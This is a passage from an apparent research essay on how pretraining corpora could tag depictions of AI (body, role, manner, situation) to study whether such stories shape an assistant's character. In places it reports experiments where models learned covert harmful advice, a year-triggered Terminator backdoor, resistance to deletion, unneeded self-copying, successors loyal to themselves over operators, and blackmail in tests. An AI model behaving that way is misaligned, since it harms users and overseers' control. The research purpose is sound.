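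It is also unclear how well the results carry over to pretraining, where developers would mostly use the tags. Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4.1 already had a polished Assistant before they were trained on the stories. To check whether that mattered, the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model, on the bare text of the stories, then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an irritable character who would rather be watching television. The AI assistant took after helpful people, and Fred took after dismissive and sarcastic ones. But transfer weakened substantially when the team diluted the stories with other text, as real pretraining would.

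The evidence on rare depictions is mixed too. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then gave harmful advice to 16% of rude users and no polite ones. A stricter test used fixed messages to rule out that the Assistant was just backing down to please an angry user, and there the rate with 100 such stories was close to zero. A clear effect in GPT-4.1 required 2,000 such stories, although 100 were enough in Kimi-K2.6.

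### Selecting a persona or matching a pattern

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues may explain why a chat assistant would pick up habits from stories about people. On this view, a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

On this account, a training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious, so a model trained to do it becomes more malicious in general. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same reply is only a sign of following instructions, and the broader change doesn't occur. Direct statements about the Assistant are also evidence of its character, which is how Marks and colleagues explain the Pangolin result.

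The rule fits the bee stories poorly. Writing a story on request about a helpful woman who starts talking about bees shows that the writer is obliging, but it doesn't suggest that the writer also has a habit of talking about bees. The habit is also so arbitrary that training is very unlikely to have selected a character from the pretraining text who already had it. For these reasons, the Truthful AI team thinks its results complicate the persona selection model and may conflict with it.

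The team's alternative explanation is that the model matches patterns in its own internal states, without needing to draw any conclusion about who the Assistant is. On this account, when a helpful character in a story hears "don't", the model is in a certain internal state, and training links that state to talking about bees. When a user says "don't" to the Assistant, the model enters a similar state, so the link carries over. Stories about dismissive characters put the model in a less similar state, so less carries over from them.

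The two accounts may be closer than they look. Marks and colleagues hold that the model represents the Assistant with much the same concepts it uses for people. If so, what the model learns about helpful people could easily apply to the Assistant too. It is harder to defend the claim that a document matters only as evidence about who the Assistant is. The difference between the accounts matters for tagging. If documents work as evidence, the important ones are those about the Assistant and AIs like it. If they work by matching internal states, a story about a kindly pharmacist who snaps under pressure could matter more than an essay on superintelligence.

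### Robots in the model's self-image

However, models clearly do draw on ideas about machines when asked about themselves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when Claude 3 Sonnet was asked how it felt or what was going on in its head, the most active features included some for androids and cyborgs, for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for being trapped. None of these stood out when the model was asked about the weather.

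There were also features for ghosts, for service work, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Some of these may not show that the model takes after such characters, since a model might draw on a concept of emotion to explain that it has none. The questions were also about the model itself, so the result doesn't cover ordinary requests, such as a customer's question about a spreadsheet.

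Later work suggests that the Assistant combines the manner of a person with the identity of a machine. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when it answered as itself, when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and when it wrote a story. In style and subject matter, the Assistant was closest to the teacher, sharing features with her about twice as often as chance would predict. But the features that make the model behave like an AI assistant, or describe itself as one, were stronger in the robot than in the other three characters.

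Characters in stories the model wrote had almost none of these assistant features beyond the early layers. The model therefore represents a story character quite differently from the Assistant, so it is more surprising that habits can carry over from one to the other. The study covers only four roles, but Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

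*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) likewise compared models' internal representations of the Assistant and a range of human and nonhuman roles, and found the Assistant near helpful professionals. This fits the tracer experiments well. If models represent the Assistant as something like a consultant or a teacher, stories about consultants and teachers should influence it.

A model can also take after a fictional robot that is nothing like an assistant, given the right cue. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the bad Terminator. The training never demonstrated those goals, so the model evidently drew on what it had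 already learned about the films.

This shows that films about robots leave something in a model that later training can bring out. It doesn't show that models take after robots by default, because the training was so specific to one character. Claude Opus 4's secret goal of making paperclips also came from a leading prompt. In both cases, the kind of AI mattered once the context had made it relevant.

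### Learning to speak as an AI

The resemblance hypothesis assumes that a model has some idea of itself for depictions to resemble, but it may not have one during pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* examines OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using copies its developers released from throughout its training. At the end of pretraining, 1.8% of the passages the model wrote in response to test prompts contained a first-person reference to being an AI. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses sample conversations, the figure was 31.1%.

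About 29% of the base model's continuations referred to an AI in the third person. It seldom wrote as an AI, and 74% of the cases where it did came from a single type of prompt, an instruction to continue a story about a chatbot. Pretraining on four trillion tokens had taught it to write about AIs, and training on about 0.65 billion tokens of sample conversations then made it write as one by default.

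Even then, the new identity was fragile. When the researcher removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, first-person AI language fell to between 5% and 7%. When the finished model had to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

These are very small models, and a leading company's assistant has been trained far more on what it is. But larger models have made similar mistakes. Marks and colleagues mention that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

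If this pattern holds more widely, a model hardly has an idea of itself during pretraining, so a document can't influence it by resembling that idea. More plausibly, pretraining teaches the model about many characters, and a document's resemblance to the Assistant takes effect later, once post-training has settled what the Assistant is like. This would be a problem for any tag that scores how closely a document resembles the model, because the annotator would have to compare the document with an Assistant that doesn't exist yet and whose manner and name may change several times before release.

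### Names and situations

A model can pick up a character's habits without sharing its name. In the sabotage and university stories, the characters' names were chosen at random from a list of more than 380, and the Assistant still picked up their habits. Names may instead help a model recognise that a general description applies to it. Pangolin works this way, and the drop in Claude's misbehaviour when a test used its own name also suggests this.

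It is less certain that a model applies a description of "an AI assistant" to itself when the description doesn't name it. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four current models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve, for every pairing of 32 qualities. The update was sometimes for "you" and sometimes for "an AI assistant". Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 18% of the comparisons that included it when the update was for itself, and in 37% when it was for "an AI assistant". Most preferences did not shift significantly, and the answers were noisy, with nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's choices flipping when the two options changed places. Still, the differences are a reason not to treat every document about a chat assistant as a document about the model.

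The sabotage stories show the influence of situation most clearly. In them, a helpful person turns harmful after an insult. The Assistant took on this habit, but mostly showed it only when a user insulted it. The character's manner also affected how readily the habit transferred. The Truthful AI team sees its findings as broadly consistent with those of Grosse and colleagues, whose example of a man dying in the desert suggests that a similar enough situation may make up for the lack of any other similarity.

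Tracer experiments haven't compared these influences directly. In the rival-pair stories, both types of character faced the same trigger. This was necessary to isolate the effect of manner, but it left no way to measure the effect of situation.

### Giving a model a different self-concept

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's self-concept affects its choices as well as what it says. They taught five open models different ideas of what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that "I" meant its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Other versions learned that it meant the process currently running, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences.

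The training consisted of 1,200 short questions and answers for each idea. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that stated or implied a desire, an intention or a value judgement. A model might learn that it ends when no copy of its weights exists, but not that this would be bad.

The models then faced hypothetical decisions. In one, a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of the current weights and replacing them with a different version. Models that identified with their weights rejected this 45 percentage points more often than the unmodified models did. Those that identified with the running process were 52 points more likely to reject ending it, and those that identified with their goal were only 8 points more likely to reject changing it. In most cases, the training also made models more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with.

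Identifying with something that can exist in several places also made models more likely to approve making a copy of themselves, even though the copy would serve no purpose. Models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved between 42% and 53% of the time, compared with 24% for models that identified with a single running process and 15% for unmodified models.

The same pattern appeared when the models had to set up a more capable successor. Unmodified models made the successor follow the human operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and they trained the successor to be a continuation of themselves about as often.

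These are answers to multiple-choice questions about invented situations, from one training run for each combination of model and self-concept, so they may not predict what a model would do with real control over its own weights. The training text was also unusual in that the Assistant itself stated what it was, and there were no robots or chatbots to take after. The experiment therefore supports one half of the resemblance hypothesis, that self-concept affects behaviour, but doesn't test whether depictions of other AIs change the self-concept.

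The kind of AI a document depicts could still matter, because different kinds tend to have different ideas of what they are. A film robot usually has one body and ends when somebody destroys it, whereas a superintelligence in a novel may copy itself onto a thousand servers and regard the loss of one as trivial. A model that absorbed either idea might think differently about shutdown or replacement. Even if AI characters pass on their habits no more readily than human characters do, they might teach a model ideas about what it is that stories about people rarely could.

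### What to record

On this evidence, a tag of only "robot" or "chatbot" would leave out most of what seems to determine a character's influence. A more useful tag would record several attributes, or facets, separately. The table lists these facets for the two invented documents from the start, one about a welding robot that blocks its off switch and one about a chat assistant that refuses to be replaced.

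| Facet | Welding robot | Tilda |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Factory robot with a body | Chat assistant |
| Role | Trains apprentices | Helps customers |
| Manner | Patient and courteous, even while refusing | Insulting once it hears the news |
| Situation | A foreman is about to switch it off | A newer model will replace it at midnight |
| Name | None | Tilda |
| What it takes itself to be | Not stated | The current model, not its successor |
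| Attitude to its work | Seems to value it | Not stated |

Manner has the strongest experimental support, followed by role. An annotator should record manner both before and during the decisive moment, because that separated the helpful characters from the dismissive ones in the tracer experiments. This can be difficult. The newsletter about Tilda, for example, reports the outburst but not what Tilda was like on an ordinary day.

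The case for recording the kind of AI is weaker, and depends on the chance that it matters in situations people never face, such as shutdown and copying. But the kind is easy to record, and without it nobody could check whether the preliminary result about AI and human characters holds up. That check would also require recording the same facets for a sample of human characters, preferably including some teachers, doctors and librarians, since the Assistant seems to resemble them most.

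## Defining the categories

Annotators need clear boundaries between kinds of AI, and everyday words like "robot" and "AI" do little to provide them. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) collected 115 fictional AIs for *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, with help from Japanese science fiction critics and writers. They found it hard to survey robots and AIs separately, because older stories called many intelligent machines robots, some robots had no body, and some AIs had one. Annotators therefore have to classify an AI by its characteristics, whatever the author calls it.

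### Nine working categories

A developer who wanted one simple list could start with the nine categories below. The first five are familiar, and the other four cover what those five leave out.

| Category | Include if | Exclude if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | The AI moves a physical body that looks like a machine | A person steers the body, or it imitates a human's looks | WALL·E |
| Embodied android | The AI moves a body that imitates a human's looks | A human brain controls the body | David in *Prometheus* |
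| Superintelligence | The AI outthinks people in nearly every field | It beats people in only one field or a few | Deep Thought in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* |
| Chatbot | The AI's main function is talking with people | The text shows that it runs on a language model | ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist |
| Language-model assistant | The AI runs on a language model and helps users | It has no helping role, such as a base model continuing a story | Claude |
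| Disembodied machine mind | A broadly intelligent AI runs on a computer or network, or in a ship or building, with no body of its own | Its main function is talking with people | Alpha 60, the computer that runs the city in *Alphaville* |
| Narrow software | The AI does one kind of task | It can take on unrelated tasks, or is only simple automation | A program that looks for tumours in X-rays |
| AI in general | The document discusses AI as a class | It describes what one particular AI does | An opinion piece about AI and jobs |
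| Unspecified | A particular AI appears, but with no clue to its kind | The text meets the test for any other category | "A highly capable AI" that designs its successor |

Some of these tests adapt the work of Christopher Noessel, who has catalogued AI characters in film and television. His *Untold AI* (2018) uses "robot" for an AI in a mobile body. Taken literally, this definition excludes a welding robot bolted to a factory floor, so a better test is whether the AI moves a body, even one fixed in place.

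The android category has two unclear boundaries, one of which is with machines that have a roughly human shape. *Gendered AI* (2019), Noessel's later survey of 327 screen characters, separates bodies that have human proportions but are still obviously robots, such as the Iron Giant's, from bodies that can pass as human. Data from *Star Trek* falls in between, with a human face but unnaturally pale skin and yellow eyes. If an android is defined as a machine that imitates a human's looks, Data is an android and the Iron Giant is a robot.

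Noessel's *Gendered AI* counts a character as an AI only if its intelligence runs on non-biological circuitry, which excludes people with machine parts. The wives in the 1975 film *The Stepford Wives* qualify because they are robots throughout, but those in the 2004 remake do not, because they have robotic bodies and their original human brains. Noessel allows exceptions such as the replicants of *Blade Runner*, which are included because they were manufactured, although at least one can bear a child. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema*, an online catalogue of films, instead groups androids with cyborgs as replicated or augmented humans. Noessel's rule suits tagging better because the purpose of tagging is to find artificial minds.

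Superintelligence is hard to portray because authors have to write characters cleverer than themselves. Noessel doubts that film or television has ever shown a true superintelligence, since the human characters keep outthinking it. If annotators judged an AI by its performance in the story, the category would be almost empty. They should go by the ability the author attributes to the AI, even if a human character defeats it.

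The narrow software category needs a lower limit, or annotators would have to tag every thermostat. *Untold AI* leaves out what Noessel calls mundane technology, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, which apparently detect whether somebody intends to walk through them. A reasonable rule for a training corpus is to skip a device unless the document treats it as intelligent.

"AI in general" and "unspecified" are easy to confuse. "AI in general" covers documents about AI as a class, such as an opinion piece predicting that AI will replace accountants. "Unspecified" covers documents with an AI character whose kind isn't stated, as in most of Tice and colleagues' scenario documents. A model may learn only from characters, but the Pangolin experiment suggests that it also learns from general statements, so the opinion piece could matter too. Merging the two categories would make it impossible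 to find out whether it does.

### Why a single list fails

"Robot" and "android" describe a body, "superintelligence" an ability, "chatbot" an interface and "language model" a mechanism. A character has all of these attributes, so the categories overlap however carefully anyone words the tests. A Roomba is a robot because of its body and narrow software because of its ability. A walking machine that runs on a language model, helps its owner and outthinks all of humanity would pass the tests for three categories.

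One way to handle overlapping categories is to rank them, so that anything with a machine body is tagged as a robot whatever else it is. But a developer who searches the corpus for language-model assistants would then miss those in robots, and a different ranking would hide some other group. The developer would also have to choose the ranking before knowing which attribute influences the model, which the tags are meant to help find out.

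Adding combined categories doesn't work either. *Gendered AI* uses nine kinds of body and three levels of ability, which makes 27 combinations. Including just three interfaces and three mechanisms would raise the total to 243, more than any annotator could keep in mind.

The most sensible way to handle overlap is to let annotators tick every category that fits, but this leaves the empty boxes ambiguous. If nobody ticked "robot", the AI might have no body, or the author might never have mentioned one. These are different depictions, because in the second case a reader can still imagine the AI as a robot, and perhaps a model might represent it as one too.

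### Recording each attribute separately

The alternative is to record each facet separately, with "not stated" as an option for each. Osawa's team and Noessel both recorded body and ability this way, though neither was thinking about training data.

Osawa and colleagues had two experts score each AI on nine factors, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They scored physical presence separately from human shape. An animal-like AI scored 0.25 for human shape, and one with a part such as a neck or a hand scored 0.75. They scored ability mainly by generality, meaning how many different things the AI could do. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team had also planned to score makers on a scale but decided that this made little sense. Names and makers are better recorded as text.

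Noessel used named categories instead of scales. The body categories in *Gendered AI* include vehicles, buildings, animal-like robots, on-screen figures and AIs with no particular body. The ability categories are narrow, general and super, where "general" means the AI can learn new subjects about as well as a person can.

Those three levels are now dated. In 2018, *Untold AI* described narrow AI as the AI of the day and general AI as speculative. Language models fit neither description well, since they can address almost any subject and outperform experts at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. An ability facet now needs a level for AIs that are superhuman in some fields, and it shouldn't define any level by what exists at the time.

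The table lists seven facets and the version of the resemblance hypothesis that each would help test. The effort ratings are rough guesses because there seem to be no published timings for this kind of work.

| Facet | Possible values | Likeness it serves | Annotator effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | None, building or ship, vehicle, machine-like, human-like | Kind | Low |
| Ability | One task, many tasks, superhuman in some fields, superhuman in nearly all | Kind | High |
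| Interface | Text chat, voice, in person, acts through software or equipment | Kind, and partly role | Low |
| Technical basis | Hand-written rules, language model, other learning system, invented technology | Kind | Medium |
| Name or maker | Copied from the text | Name | Very low |
| Role towards humans | Assistant, adviser, worker, companion, ruler, enemy | Conduct and role | Medium |
| Situation | In training, under test, deployed, being retired | Situation | High |

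One sentence in a document is usually enough to tag the AI's body and interface. Ability takes longer because the clues are scattered and authors exaggerate. Technical basis is quick to tag in most fiction, where the answer is "not stated", but for news reports the annotator has to know something about the products. The AI's role is often clear from its job, although some characters change sides.

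Situation is probably the hardest category to define, because it changes as the story goes on. *Gendered AI* tags characters who change by their final state. That rule works for bodies in a film survey, but it suits situation poorly because so many fictional AIs end up switched off or destroyed. It would be more useful to record the AI's situation when it makes the choice that determines its behaviour label. For example, an AI that lies to its testers in chapter two and is dismantled in chapter nine would be tagged as under test.

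Because the evidence for likeness in kind is weak, a developer who can tag only a few facets should tag role and situation before grading every AI's ability. The table leaves out manner because it describes how the AI acts, so it belongs with the behaviour label.

### Six cases

The next table applies both schemes to six well-known depictions. The first row lists every category that an annotator could defend choosing from the single list, and the other rows give the facets.

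| | HAL 9000 | Data | Skynet | Samantha | Agent-4 | News report about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single list** | Disembodied machine mind | Embodied android | Disembodied machine mind or superintelligence | Chatbot or disembodied machine mind, later superintelligence | Disembodied machine mind or language-model assistant | Language-model assistant |
| **Body** | Spaceship | Human-like | None of its own | None | None | None |
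| **Ability** | Many tasks | Many tasks, some superhuman | Superhuman, at least in war | Many tasks, later superhuman | Superhuman in AI research | Many tasks |
| **Interface** | Voice, ship's controls | In person | Military networks | Voice, user's files and email | Acts through software | Text chat |
| **Technical basis** | Not stated in the film | Invented "positronic" brain | Learning system | Not stated | Language model with further training | Language model |
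| **Name or maker** | HAL 9000 | Data, Noonien Soong | Skynet, Cyberdyne Systems | Samantha, sold as OS1 | Agent-4, OpenBrain | ChatGPT, OpenAI |
| **Role** | Runs the ship for its crew | Ship's officer | Defence system, then enemy | Assistant, then partner | Researcher | Assistant |
| **Situation** | Deployed, then facing disconnection | Deployed | Newly deployed, then facing shutdown | Deployed, then leaves | In use inside the company, then under suspicion | Deployed |

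HAL, Data and ChatGPT each clearly fit one category in the single list, but the others each fit at least two. Two careful annotators could follow all the rules and still disagree about Samantha, the operating system that a lonely man falls in love with in *Her*.

AIs that clearly fit the same category can still differ greatly. HAL and Skynet could both count as disembodied machine minds, but HAL chats and plays chess with a small crew, while Skynet starts a nuclear war. When Osawa and colleagues grouped their AIs by statistical similarity, the two fell into different clusters. HAL's cluster included a combat aircraft and a racing car, and averaged 0.93 for physical presence and 0.06 for human shape. Skynet was grouped with AIs that run networks and facilities, which scored lower for physical presence and much higher for generality.

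HAL also shows why the tag has to describe the document and not the character. *Gendered AI* classes HAL's body as architectural, fixed to the walls, which fits the film. The film doesn't really explain how HAL works, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel, scientists grew its brain as neural networks using a learning program, which makes it much more like a modern model. A chapter of the novel and a review of the film should therefore get different entries for technical basis. Skynet's body also varies from film to film. It has no body of its own in the early *Terminator* films, uses a woman's face on a screen in *Terminator Salvation*, and takes over a human-looking body in *Terminator Genisys*.

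In one scene, a human stand-in acts as Samantha's body for an evening. *Gendered AI* still codes her as disembodied, which seems right because the arrangement is brief and goes badly. An AI should count as embodied only if it has regular use of a body.

Agent-4, from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the case closest to a real model. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It explains that its AIs are neural networks trained first to predict internet text and then to follow instructions, which is how developers make real assistants. Agent-4's main task is research towards building its successor, Agent-5, and it works cautiously to avoid proving right the people who are worried about it. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in one of the scenario's two endings the company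 discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

Agent-4 fails the test for superintelligence if it is superhuman only at AI research, though many people would call it a superintelligence. The facets make this disagreement less important, because an analyst can search for every AI that is superhuman in at least one field, or only for those that are superhuman in nearly all, without retagging the documents.

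A news report about ChatGPT is usually the easiest of the six. The exceptions are reports that reproduce a long conversation. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at the *New York Times*, published the transcript of a two-hour exchange with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how people and chatbots build stories together, finds that the chatbot was cast as several characters during the conversation. When Roose asked who had trained it, the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and added a little story about each. An annotator should record Microsoft as the maker and treat the three names as part of the chatbot's behaviour. When a character's account of itself conflicts with the narrator's or reporter's, the annotator should fill in the facets from the narrator's or reporter's account.

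### Older chatbots and language models

ELIZA matched keywords in what people typed and filled in prepared replies, while ChatGPT generates its replies with a language model. Someone reading a short article about "a chatbot" often can't tell which of the two the chatbot resembles more.

The publication date helps the annotator infer the technical basis of the AI in a document. A 2016 article about a bank's chatbot is probably about scripted software, and one from 2025 is probably about a language model. Product names can mislead, because companies replace the software and keep the brand. Amazon's Alexa gave largely scripted answers for about a decade before the company rebuilt it around language models in 2025. The annotator should record the publication date alongside the name, and mark the technical basis "not stated" if the date is also missing. Under the single list, such a document would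 go under "chatbot", because nothing in it shows that a language model is involved.

Searching for the phrases that language models use about themselves would find very little. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, one of its two collections of pretraining text, and "I am a language model" appears 0.03 times. These phrases identify transcripts of assistants, and most articles about assistants don't contain them.

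A language model may distinguish less sharply than an engineer does between AI systems built in different ways. Marks and colleagues note that internal features for older chatbots such as Alexa, and for computer-controlled video game characters, are often active when a language model is talking with a user. This suggests that the model's representation of its own role includes machines that work quite differently. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to record interface and technical basis separately, so that an analyst can group Alexa with ChatGPT or separate them.

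### Assistants in robots

The facets can describe a household robot that runs a language-model assistant without conflict. It has a machine-like body, an in-person interface and a language model as its technical basis. The definitions still need a rule for how much hardware counts as a body.

An AI can reasonably be said to have a body if it can move something physical to carry out its decisions. A smart speaker's assistant has no body by this test, because it can't move the speaker's case, microphone or light. A robot vacuum cleaner does have one, as does a ship's computer that steers and opens doors. This is why HAL's entry is "spaceship", even though HAL counts as disembodied on the single list. "Disembodied" there only means that HAL has no body separate from the ship. This confusing usage is one more reason to prefer the facets.

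Annotators should also avoid treating a human-like body as a sign of a human-like character. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) sorts machines by how far they mislead people into seeing them as human. A human-shaped robot starts at the first level because of its design. A chatbot has no body, but it can reach the third and highest level by claiming to have feelings and a self. As with a robot vacuum cleaner, its level depends on what it claims about itself. Separate facets for body and self-description let annotators accurately record a chatbot that insists it is a person or an android that repeatedly says it isn't.

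### Language models that become superintelligent

Some stories begin with an assistant much like ChatGPT and end with something close to a god. A single label can describe only the beginning or the end. Noessel's rule of tagging the final state would put all of these stories under superintelligence, along with Deep Thought, and omit that they started with a language model.

The loss could be serious. A chat assistant has little in common with Deep Thought, a giant computer that spends millions of years on one question. But a superintelligence that used to be a chat assistant was once the same kind of AI as the model being trained. If resemblance matters at all, this is probably the kind of superintelligence story that matters most, and the AI Futures Project has conceded something similar about *AI 2027*.

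Separately named systems, such as Agent-4 and Agent-5, can each have their own entry. If a single AI changes, as Samantha does, the annotator should record its ability at the time of the main decision and note what it was at the start. The technical basis usually stays the same, so a language model that becomes superintelligent is still a language model unless the author says it has rebuilt itself as something else.

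### Scoring how much an AI resembles the model

Some developers will want one number for each document instead of seven facets. There are at least three ways to get it.

The simplest method is to ask the annotator to rate how much the AI resembles a current assistant, on a scale from 1 to 5. This takes one question and allows for similarities that nobody thought to list. But the answer depends on what the annotator thinks an assistant is like. An annotator who uses one to draft letters and another who uses one to write software may score the same document differently, and nobody could tell why from the scores.

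A score can also come from the facets. The developer writes down the model's own value for each facet, gives each facet a weight, and calculates

score = total weight of the facets that match ÷ total weight of the facets that the document states.

This example compares AIs on body, interface, technical basis and role, all weighted equally. Suppose one model will be a customer-service assistant and another will be a research agent. Both run on a language model and have no body. The assistant helps customers through text chat, while the research agent acts through software and carries out long technical projects mostly alone. The table compares them with Agent-4, Tilda and the welding robot.

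| AI in the document | Score for the customer-service assistant | Score for the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tilda | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |
| Agent-4 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 4 of 4 = 1.00 |
| Welding robot | 0 of 3 = 0.00 | 0 of 3 = 0.00 |

Tilda and the robot have only three facets to compare because their documents don't state a technical basis. A weakness of the formula is that a document with a single matching fact would also score 1.00, so the number of facets compared should always accompany the score.

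The weights are a bigger problem. The robot scores zero, but unlike Tilda it is courteous, as both models presumably will be. If the developer adds manner as a fifth facet with five times the weight of any other, the robot scores 5/8 (0.63) against the customer-service assistant and Tilda scores 3/8 (0.38), so the same annotations produce the opposite ranking. The experiments so far justify giving manner a high weight, but they don't establish how high it should be.

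Adding up matches may not be the right calculation. A sum fits the tracer experiments reasonably well, but not the case of the man dying in the desert, who would score close to zero on almost every facet except situation. The facets also overlap. Nearly every AI that runs on a language model also communicates in text, so a sum counts much the same similarity twice. *Story Imprinting* deliberately leaves open how to calculate the similarity between a model's internal states.

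A developer could also measure resemblance inside a model instead of using an annotator. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and compared it with the activity when the model answered as itself. "Generalist" was among the five closest roles in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" in two. The furthest were characters such as fools, zealots, pirates and poets. "Robot" was not among the five closest or five furthest roles in any model.

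This method could pick up associations that no annotator would guess, such as the one between GPT-4.1's Assistant and elite universities. For now it is a poor substitute for tagging. It measures what happens when a model plays a character on request, which may differ from what happens when it learns from a document about that character. The results also vary between models. Llama 3.3 70B's Assistant was close to a teacher and a reviewer, while Qwen 3 32B's was close to a facilitator and a moderator. The method also requires an existing model, but Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions in the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, so a developer might be able to get a rough measurement before post-training.

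For most purposes, it is probably best to record the facets for every document and ask annotators for a direct score on a small sample. If the two differ, someone can read those documents to check whether the annotators noticed a likeness that the facets don't capture.

### Why facets outlast a stored score

The AI assistants that a document is supposed to resemble keep changing. In early 2023 a typical assistant could only answer questions in a chat window. Assistants now also search the web, run code, handle email and work through long tasks with little supervision.

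An annotator who scored documents for resemblance in 2023 would have put Tilda near the top and HAL near the bottom. HAL operates equipment, has long-term responsibility for a mission and finds out that the people it works with intend to disconnect it. That was far from anything a chatbot did then, but it is much closer to the office-agent tests in which Claude models resorted to blackmail. The old score would now be wrong, and correcting it would require rereading the document.

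The facets would still be correct, because HAL, for example, speaks aloud and controls a ship whatever the latest models can do. The developer only has to describe the new model, choose new weights and rerun the calculation, which takes minutes even for a very large corpus. The developer can also wait to make the comparison until post-training has settled the Assistant's character.

Facets do go out of date, though more slowly. The value "language model" is useful while most AIs in the corpus are something else, but it will become less useful as more of the text is about language models. New attributes may also matter later. Marks and colleagues list several traits that an assistant might need and that fictional characters seldom have, such as being comfortable without a lasting memory or working alongside many copies of itself. None of the seven facets covers memory or copies. Annotators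 should therefore save the sentence or two that led them to each answer. Someone who later needs a new facet can then often fill it in from those sentences without rereading the whole document.

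## Applying the tags to real documents

Tagging every document in a training corpus on all seven facets would be far too expensive, even with a large language model. A developer can instead run a cheap search for documents that might mention AI, have annotators carefully label a sample of them, and train a small classifier on those labels to tag the rest. Each step can miss some types of AI more often than others, so a small overall error can still include a large error in the count of one type, such as androids.

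### Finding documents that mention AI

The nearest existing tool for the search is the blocklist that Tice and colleagues wrote by hand to filter their corpus. One part flags any document that contains at least one of 221 terms, which include the names of AI companies, AI safety organisations and fictional villains such as Skynet, as well as general vocabulary such as "LLM". The other part targets negative portrayals of non-human intelligences. It flags a document that contains both a negative term, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction", and one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot" or "autonomous system", anywhere in the text. The second part produced most of the flags.

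The team tested the list on 529 documents it had labelled itself. In 230 of these, an AI was misaligned or some other non-human mind was in conflict with people. The aim was to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. The final list removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which changed how the trained model behaved. The list's recall (the share of relevant documents it catches) is less certain than the test suggests, because the team had found many of the test documents by searching for science fiction terms. A story that only calls its robot by name would seldom have been among them.

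It is a mistake to require a negative word when searching for documents to tag. A story about a loyal robot may not contain one, and leaving out such stories would make the documents' portrayal of robots look more negative than it is once somebody adds behaviour labels. Dropping the requirement brings in irrelevant documents, such as advertisements for robot vacuum cleaners, but annotators can reject those later, while they never see documents that the search missed.

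Each type also has its own problems with vocabulary:

| Type | What a keyword list misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A robot called only by its name, or "the machine" | The website file robots.txt, surgical robots that a surgeon steers |
| Embodied android | "Replicant", "synthetic" | Android phones |
| Superintelligence | A godlike computer called only by its name | Shop listings for books with "superintelligence" in the title |
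| Chatbot | "Virtual agent", "the help window" | A "chat with our bot" button on an unrelated page |
| Language-model assistant | Tilda, or any product too new for the list | Claude Monet, the star sign Gemini, electrical transformers |
| Disembodied machine mind | "The ship", when the ship itself is speaking | Manuals for mainframe computers |
| Narrow software | "The system flagged her scan" | "Algorithm" in a mathematics textbook |
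| AI in general | "Thinking machines" | "AI" meaning artificial insemination |
| Unspecified | "The system", "the program" | "Agent" meaning an estate agent or a spy |

The blocklist also has some of these problems. The word "transformer" alone is enough to flag a document, and the negative nouns include "goals", so the list would probably also flag a report on a robot football tournament. Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they needed to remove nearly everything about AI, and they advise against using the list for a production model.

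Even a stricter list of search terms lets in a lot of irrelevant text. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) searched 9,821 annual reports from British companies for mentions of AI, excluding vague terms such as "automation". They checked 474 of the matching passages, and in 165 of them the search term didn't refer to AI. Annotators therefore need a "none" label for false matches.

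A large model should also read several thousand of the documents the search didn't flag. Suppose the search flags a tenth of the corpus and 3% of those documents contain an android. If one in every thousand unflagged documents also contains an android, the search has missed almost a quarter of the documents with androids. A sample of only a few hundred unflagged documents would probably include none of the missed ones.

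### Documents, passages or characters

Annotators next need to know whether to tag the whole document, each passage or each character. This choice arises, for example, with an invented novella in which Pim, a loyal farm robot, hides a family from Oversight, a hostile superintelligence that has seized the country's power stations.

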